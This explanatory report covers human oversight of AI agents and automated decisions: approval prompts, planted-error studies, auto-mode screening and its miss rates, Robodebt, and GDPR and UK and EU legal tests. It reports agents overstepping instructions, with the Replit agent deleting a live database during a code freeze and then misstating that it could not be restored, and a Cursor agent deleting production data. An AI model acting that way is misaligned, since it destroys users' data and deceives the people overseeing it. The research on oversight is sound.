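Before evaluating the full set of 200,000 simulated collisions, the team fixed the definitions, the random seeds and the statistical procedure. The agent could explore other ideas in separate copies of the analysis, but it needed a person's permission to change the main one. All four values of I₃ were within 2% of the published ones. The agent had instructions not to use the published values as targets, though nothing technically prevented it from looking them up.

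The agent then investigated why the simulated detector shifted I₃. An early test on 1,000 collisions suggested that discarding muons with too much other activity around them shifted I₃ by 0.66. With the final definitions, the shift was 0.24 in the same collisions and 0.043 in the full set, with an uncertainty of 0.019. A system that writes up its most striking result could have published the early figure of 0.66.

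Even the final number is only about 2.3 times its uncertainty, and the team singled out this step because its effect was the largest of ten. A second calculation gave a similar shift, but it used the same collisions. The follow-up is more convincing because it clearly shows that the step removes muons unevenly. Only 9% of muons very close to a quark survived the step, compared with 97% to 98% of those far from one.

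Gao and colleagues reduce log reading by requiring every number in the results to come from fixed scripts that run on stored files. A reviewer can rerun the scripts and doesn't need to follow the agent's reasoning. As in PACE-SIMS, people focus on the rules and any changes to them. The researchers didn't record how much time people spent on the project, so they don't claim how much the agent sped it up.

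### Stepping in between rounds

Fixed definitions suit studies whose question is settled at the start, while DiscoveryAgent is for studies whose question changes as results come in. It works in rounds, testing one hypothesis per round without interruption. Between rounds, the scientist reads a summary of the findings, questions the audit agent, then selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. In an astronomy project, 16 rounds covered 190 versions of a model, so the astronomer made one decision for about every 12 versions.

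These pauses gave an economist the chance to correct a recurring problem. The economist wanted to describe how the cost of home insurance in Florida had changed, but could see from the hypotheses and summaries that the agent kept trying to establish causes.

A pause is less useful when the mistake is hidden in the code. In round 3 of a genetics project, the agent identified families of related genes by the first letters of their names. It put every gene whose name starts with "CD" into one family, which is biologically meaningless and undermined the round's conclusion. A biologist would probably have spotted this at once in a list of the families, but an audit revealed it only after the project had moved on.

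Because the logs are long, DiscoveryAgent has another agent read them. This saves a great deal of time, but the scientist has to think of the right question. A short standard list of questions to ask at every pause might help. It could cover how the original agent defined each group, which data it left out and what it tried without success.

Some evidence suggests that the scientist's choices also improve the results. On the protein task, a version steered by a scientist reached a typical correlation of 0.551 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous version. Queen and colleagues caution that the runs also differed in models and budgets, so steering may not explain the whole difference.

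### Letting the system decide when to ask

Weidener and colleagues leave the timing of pauses to the system. In the semi-autonomous mode of their system, Deep Research, an agent decides after each cycle of work whether to continue or consult the user. It should pause in seven situations:

- Findings that affect the main hypothesis contradict each other.
- The user's question has more than one possible meaning.
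- The possible next steps lead in incompatible directions.
- The hypothesis is well supported and stable.
- The work so far has answered the question well enough.
- The same evidence supports competing conclusions.
- The next step is a complex analysis that the user didn't request.

By default, this mode allows at most five cycles. The fully autonomous mode allows 20 and doesn't pause for the user at all.

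The seven rules are good at finding choices that belong to the scientist but poor at finding mistakes. A wrong calculation that gives a clear answer contradicts nothing, and it may even make the hypothesis look well supported. Such mistakes are likely to be common, since the system's data-analysis agent got 48.8% right on BixBench, a demanding set of computational biology questions, when it had to write its own answers.

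The system keeps its records manageable by maintaining a running summary of the objective, hypothesis, methods and findings. Weidener and colleagues argue that raw logs make the important points hard to find among failed attempts and digressions. That is true for someone deciding what to do next, but a reviewer checking whether a system reported only its best result needs the failed attempts. The final report links each claim to the tasks that produced the evidence, which helps a reader check the claim but not find out what else the system tried.

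Some errors don't show up in any log because the data never included the fact needed to spot them. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. The agent finds a pattern that depends on a few days with very few recorded steps. The person may have walked little on those days, or may have taken off the watch that counts their steps. The code and the calculation would be the same either way, and none of the seven rules clearly calls for a pause. Zhu wants agents to notice such days and ask about them, because the person can easily say when they wear the watch but may not realise that it matters.

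## Agents that ask for approval at each step

Deep Research pauses only when one of its seven rules applies. In contrast, general-purpose agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have usually asked the user to approve many of their actions before taking them. These agents edit files, run code and change databases, often on the user's own computer, and a single session can produce hundreds of approval prompts. Programmers are the main users, but analysts also see these prompts when they use the agents to clean tables or query databases.

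Requiring approval at each step is, in principle, the closest supervision in any of the eight cases. How much it achieves depends on whether people can judge what they are approving and whether they still try to after dozens of requests.

### What a prompt shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval prompt displayed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both the old and the new word. The user had to work out from this code that only one word would change. One option was to approve and never be asked about that editing command again, although the same command can change any other file.

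Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Suppose the roads department's agent asks to run a script called clean.py, and the prompt shows only that name. The officer would need to know which files the script changes, whether it overwrites the residents' original reports, whether anyone could restore them, and whether the task requires any of this. Even with those answers, the officer might not learn that the script drops reports without a house number, which damages no file but can change the ranking.

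Approving an agent's actions and checking its results are different tasks, and people who do one well don't necessarily do the other. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

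The form of the prompt may matter. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products instead show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

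### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that. If one prompt in 100 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99%. The lower approval rate for plans is also ambiguous, because people may reject a plan just to improve it, whereas a routine command leaves little to improve.

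Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with every prompt off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned them all off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without approving its steps. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40% (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*; gu-log, *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions*, 2026). But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

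Anthropic interprets these numbers as a sign that users increasingly trust the agents and are moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in, but it acknowledges that some users may only have changed a default setting that never suited them (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as published by The Greek Courier, 2026). The agents also improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

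The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching closely. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by saying no at the next prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people objected less often overall.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave their agents more freedom approved actions without a close look more often, and the survey found no link between autonomy and the use of other safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they fit the usage data. Experienced users do seem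 to watch their agents, but mainly to catch them doing the wrong task, so this doesn't replace a check on dangerous actions.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used agents and how long they had used them, so heavy use alone probably doesn't explain it.

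### What people catch when someone plants an error

The direct way to measure vigilance is to plant something that people should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

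Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts, and its testers had no files of their own to lose. People who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall. Even if people on real projects were three times as careful, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

A wrong result is harder to spot than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the compulsory automatic checks didn't detect. One of these tasks was to add up a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance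 should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

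Participants fixed the other two by less direct routes. Almost everyone checked something, but many of the checks could not have revealed the defect. Participants didn't notice this, and in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. The 39% success rate depends on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

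In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on data analysis. Ninety people, most of them at least moderately experienced in data analysis, rated ten statements about visits to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One of these was that 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70 came from email. The analysis had left out the age filter, so the figure was for visitors of all ages. A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw the code and its output, and a third saw the steps of the analysis in a panel that marked any error in red.

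| What participants saw | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps, with errors marked | 2.79 | −2.17 |

When people saw only the statements, they believed the wrong ones at least as readily as the right ones. Seeing code made them doubtful on average, but didn't convince them that anything was wrong. The last row shows only that people believe a correct warning, because the panel had already located the errors. In real use, a second agent would have to find the missing filter first. If it didn't, the tidy list of steps might make the wrong figure more convincing. The experiment did not test this case.

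Better displays don't always help people find errors themselves. In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned record of an agent's work, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. Even with the audit agent from Queen and colleagues, reviewers found on average only about a tenth of the 36 planted errors.

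A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Those experiments predate today's agents, but newer experiments suggest the result may carry over, partly because people can put real effort into checks that can't reveal the error.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. Testing can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to supervise it as it runs. That takes expertise, critical judgement and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. Using the agent gives people less practice at all three, so they gradually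 get worse at supervising it.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train agents partly on users' reactions, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right.

Only parts of this argument rest on measurements. Experiments have repeatedly found that people accept wrong suggestions from machines, and Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions went on. But a drop within one session is fatigue or habit, which a break might cure. A lasting loss of skill is a separate claim, which Mitchell and colleagues support with self-reports, studies of other kinds of automation, and early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Applying those findings to people who supervise agents for months is an inference, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

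The programming experiment supports half of the argument. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, so a person who lost the skill would probably catch fewer. However, Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and the number of defects fixed. Luthra and colleagues report that the scientist who directed the X-ray agents at Brookhaven did not get worse either, detecting 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. Neither study followed people long enough to detect a slow decline.

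Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the work of keeping supervisors alert. Their remedies include the following:

- The person records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.
- The employer plants known errors and gives people a break or retraining if they miss them.
- People regularly do the underlying task without AI.
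- Shifts and rotations limit how long anyone supervises.
- The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it.

They admit that some of these have drawbacks. Users may dislike a system that slows them down, and an employer could misuse records of how carefully people review. They haven't tested all of them together, though the gap between CAT's blind test and its live pilots is a reason to have people record a judgement first.

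Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts on the person's authority, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The programming experiment partly supports both sides. After participants learned how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence barely changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement. People can improve when told what they missed, but an ordinary user who approves a bad action may never find out.

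In reply to the second objection, they agree that better explanations and logs are necessary but argue that these won't solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no display can make up for an exhausting shift. The small studies of redesigned displays support the first point. The third objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has shown this yet, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that approvals from inattentive people are a poor basis for training an agent to behave well. This seems the strongest of the three replies because it doesn't depend on any claim about lost skills.

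### A deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports. The agent deleted the live database anyway. It then wrongly reported that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

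A check during the run would have stopped the deletion. Lemkin had asked for one, but only in the agent's instructions, so nothing enforced it. If the database had refused every change until he confirmed it, even a badly worded confirmation request would probably have been enough, because he would have had reason to refuse any change during a freeze. A clearer objective wouldn't have helped, because the instructions already ruled out the deletion. Approving a plan might not have helped either, since the agent was ignoring what it had agreed to do. Reviewing the final result would have come too late.

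Replit's own fixes went further. It began separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones, improved the restore function, and added a planning-only mode. Separating the databases means that an agent working on new software can't reach the live data, even if nobody is watching.

An approval prompt might not have prevented a similar loss in April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to a test environment, but the volume also held the live data. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the hosting company's system accepted the command without confirmation. The recent backups were on the same volume, and the newest usable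 copy was three months old. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect a car, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The founder might well have approved a prompt to delete a test volume. Login credentials that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the loss, and a backup stored elsewhere would have limited the harm to the inconvenience of restoring the data.

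### Alternatives to constant prompts

Designers have several ways to ask less often, and most can be combined.

| Design | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan once | Whether the steps are right | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Limit permissions | What the agent can reach | Limits can block legitimate work, and don't protect what is inside them |
| Work on a copy | Whether to keep the finished changes | The final review may be long |
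| Make actions reversible | Whether to undo something | Somebody has to notice the mistake |
| Ask only about consequential actions | Whether a flagged action goes ahead | The system has to recognise which ones matter |

Human review seems most useful when people are reviewing the agent's plan, given how often they send plans back. Plan approval works best when software makes the agent follow the plan, as in the two-review design of PACE-SIMS. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers tend to assume a plan accurately describes what the agent will do, which is risky if nothing enforces the plan.

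A sandbox, a closed area in which the agent can work freely, removes most approval prompts. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. But the agent can still ruin any file it is allowed to change, and users are tempted to switch off a sandbox that keeps blocking ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that were too strict or too loose in 41 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

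With YoloFS, an agent appears to change the real files, but the system holds every change separately until the user has seen a summary and accepts it. After each command, the agent also sees what actually changed and can undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with a hidden harmful side effect. In the other three, the change remained, but the user could still reject it at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and asked the user fewer questions. The final decision still depends on a person reading the changes, but as one list of effects rather than hundreds of commands.

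Some actions cannot be undone, such as leaking a password or delivering a message, so YoloFS asks for approval before the agent reads sensitive files. Recovery can also fail for ordinary reasons. Among incidents with a known outcome, Zhong and colleagues found that 40% caused some permanent loss and only 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report a disaster than a small mishap, so the typical incident is probably less damaging than these figures suggest.

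The remaining design lets the agent take routine actions on its own and requires approval for the rest. In Anthropic's version, auto mode, a second model checks each action that could do real harm. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The second model allowed 17% of those actions, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a model with those rates would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones.

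For most people that is better than clicking through 10,000 prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which seems right given the 17%.

This automatic screening is not designed to catch a bad analysis. Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and dropping 200 incomplete records from a table is none of these. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or live systems, and 57% wanted it to ask when their instructions were ambiguous. In data work, questions about ambiguous instructions often matter more.

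The roads department could therefore give its agent a copy of the 1,200 reports and no access to the originals or to any live system. The agent could then clean the copy without asking permission for each command. Before counting causes, it would show the officer the 200 reports it had removed, sorted by district and reason for removal. Even an officer who can't read code can judge whether the agent should have removed them.

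## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the legal test of human involvement

In the roads example, an officer sees which reports the agent has removed before anyone relies on the ranking. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency instead removed most of the staff checks that came between a mismatch in its records and a demand for money. The agency, now called Services Australia, gives the scheme's official name as the Income Compliance Program, but most people know it as Robodebt.

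The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, published its report in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview, which describes how the scheme worked, who had to catch its errors and who had warned against it.

### From a mismatch to a debt

People on benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight, while employers gave the tax office a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The agency had compared the two for years. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with large mismatches and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained, required the employer to give more exact pay details. The agency considered raising a debt only after these checks.

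Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the other steps. The agency planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, about 14 times as many per tax year as officers had previously reviewed. At the old pace, the work would have taken 43 years.

The system showed the employer's figure to recipients, who had to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, agreed with the figure or gave no explanation that the agency accepted, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result. The agency could add a 10% penalty. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

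Robodebt used simple automation, not machine learning: the system matched records, divided and subtracted according to fixed rules. It is still a useful case for judging how much checking AI workflows need. The agency, like the designers of those workflows, had to decide what a person must see before anyone acts on the output, and the error is unusually easy to follow.

### How averaging creates a debt

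Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the Robodebt system divides that total by 26.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
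| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The person correctly reported no earnings while on benefit, but the averaged figures show A$1,000 in every one of those fortnights. To see what this does to the debt, take some invented benefit rates. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn A$100 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to

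500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The agency therefore appears to have overpaid the person A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although the person actually owes nothing.

Every figure a checker might look up is correct, including the A$26,000 the employer paid, and so is the division. The mistake is assuming that the money arrived evenly over the year. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have put A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

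Checking a small sample of debts against payslips would have exposed the problem. Even if only one debt in five were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong debt about 99% of the time. The agency ran a pilot and a manual version in 2015, but launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating either.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is only partly right, because staff handled the cases in the manual version of the scheme and still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond. An officer who has to apply the averaging rule will produce the same wrong debt as the software, but more slowly. Earlier officers had prevented such errors because they could ask the employer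 for the missing details.

### Who had to catch the errors

Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work themselves. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had said that people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or wouldn't help. The agency left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told compliance officers to direct people to the online system.

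Many people never responded, and some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. At that rate, some 520,000 of the 866,857 planned cases would go to averaging without a reply. Even people who did respond could end up with a debt after truthfully confirming their employer's total for the year, and nobody had warned them that the system would then average it.

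The software also sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match. The agency had not tested the screens with users before the launch, and its own compliance officers struggled with the system.

### The warnings

Staff at the Department of Social Services had spotted the central mistake before the scheme began. In late 2014, the department's lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. Its policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. A February 2015 briefing to ministers still included the department's advice that the law would have to change.

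By 3 March, the proposal going to Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found the proposal misleading, Law Society Journal reports.

Experts found the flaw when they reviewed the proposal, so review of the plan worked at first. Cabinet then approved a description that left out the step the experts had objected to. Angelidis and colleagues' remark about satellite maps, that people can check only what they are shown, also applies to ministers.

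Checks on individual cases didn't stop the scheme. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the agency kept using averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission found that the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the tribunal presented no real obstacle to the scheme. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began.

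### What it cost

The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The counts may differ because not every notice led to an unlawful debt.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the government announced in May 2020 that it would refund repayments on debts calculated by income averaging, and Services Australia later reduced the outstanding debts to zero. A first class-action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, but SBS notes that it did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

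About 125,000 people registered for a share, which averaged A$3,800. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, above the A$1.7 billion the whole package was supposed to save.

The Royal Commission recommended that future automated decisions come with a clear path to review, explanations in plain language, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. Access to the rules would probably have helped most with Robodebt, because a welfare lawyer could have found the error in the averaging rule without seeing any case files, and fixing the rule would have corrected the error for everyone affected.

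A rule that was lawful when written can also become unlawful later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines another Australian welfare system, where the software stayed the same after the law changed. In November 2024, officials told the Ombudsman that some decisions to cancel people's income support might have been unlawful. Somebody therefore has to check the rules again whenever the law changes.

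### When a decision counts as automated

Data protection law deals with a narrower matter than the quality of a workflow's checks. It separates decisions that a machine takes about an individual from decisions that a person takes with a machine's help. In the European Union, the dividing line is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out the three conditions for the article to apply:

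- There is a decision about a person.
- It rests solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects, such as the refusal of a benefit, or similarly significant ones, such as the refusal of an online loan application.

The article prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

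Robodebt would probably have met all three conditions. A debt has legal effects, and the agency intended most debts to be issued without an officer looking at them. The exception for decisions authorised by law would have been hard to use, because averaging contradicted the law on benefits.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". European regulators said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores other companies used to make decisions. The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

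Suppose a bank clerk refuses almost everyone with a credit score below 600. On the ten-level scale of automation, the score is at most a suggestion, about level 4, because the clerk makes the final decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling, however, the credit agency may already have made that decision by producing the score. The court's test depends on how people use an output, which a workflow diagram doesn't show.

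It is harder to say how strong is too strong. A high rate of agreement is not conclusive, as with the planning reports that officers approved unchanged. Records of why the clerk overruled some scores would be better evidence.

In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rule, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when the ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since ended the violations and appealed against the fine.

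### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The UK has kept a version of this distinction but changed its legal consequences. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

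Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have generally been allowed to make significant decisions this way, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

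The Act ordinarily requires someone to take a real part in the decision, but it uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never looked.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what this involves in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on which it has consulted. The reviewer should:

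- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The test applies to every decision about a person, and the review must happen before the decision takes effect. Several designs in the earlier cases would therefore fail it if they produced significant decisions about people.

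| Design | Does it count as meaningful involvement under the draft? |
|---|---|
| An expert approves the rules in advance, as in PACE-SIMS | No, because designing a system doesn't influence a particular outcome |
| People check a sample, as with Consult | Only for the cases they check |
| Staff handle low-confidence cases, as at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Only for the cases they handle |
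| An officer reviews every record, as with Extract | Yes, if the officer meets the conditions above |
| Someone reviews a decision after a complaint | No, because the decision has already taken effect |

The ICO has good reason to reject spot checks. Suppose a benefits office automates 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of which are wrong, and officers check a random 400. The office will get a good estimate of its error rate, but the officers can expect to find only about 40 of the wrong decisions. The other 960 or so people will still lose money.

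The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, still advises organisations to test the system by sampling, with a set sampling method, target accuracy and acceptable error rate. They should also log every decision that a reviewer overrules, with the reasons, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. Optionally, they can give reviewers deliberately misleading information, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands for its testers. An organisation that did all this would know how often its system is wrong and how often its reviewers notice.

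Organisations can easily confuse human involvement with human intervention, which ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* defines as a review that someone asks for after an automated decision. Involvement determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply, while intervention is one of the remedies when they do. The more permissive UK law relies more heavily on intervention. Robodebt shows why this is risky, because a review on request helps only people who receive the notice, understand it and have the evidence to challenge it. UK law does require organisations to inform people and give them access to a person, whereas the Australian agency made itself hard to reach.

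It's less clear how the ICO's draft would treat a fixed rule like averaging. Under the draft, a system that only applies a rule set by a person, such as refusing a type of payment card, doesn't make a decision of its own. A government department could argue that dividing income by 26 is equally mechanical. The argument would probably fail, because Robodebt analysed personal records to conclude that someone owed money, and the ICO says elsewhere that automated decision-making needs neither AI nor a complex algorithm. Simple rules can do as much harm as complicated models, so the final guidance should settle the point explicitly.

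An ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and in October it asked for evidence about AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk.

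### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems that it classes as high-risk, including some for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

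- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

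The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

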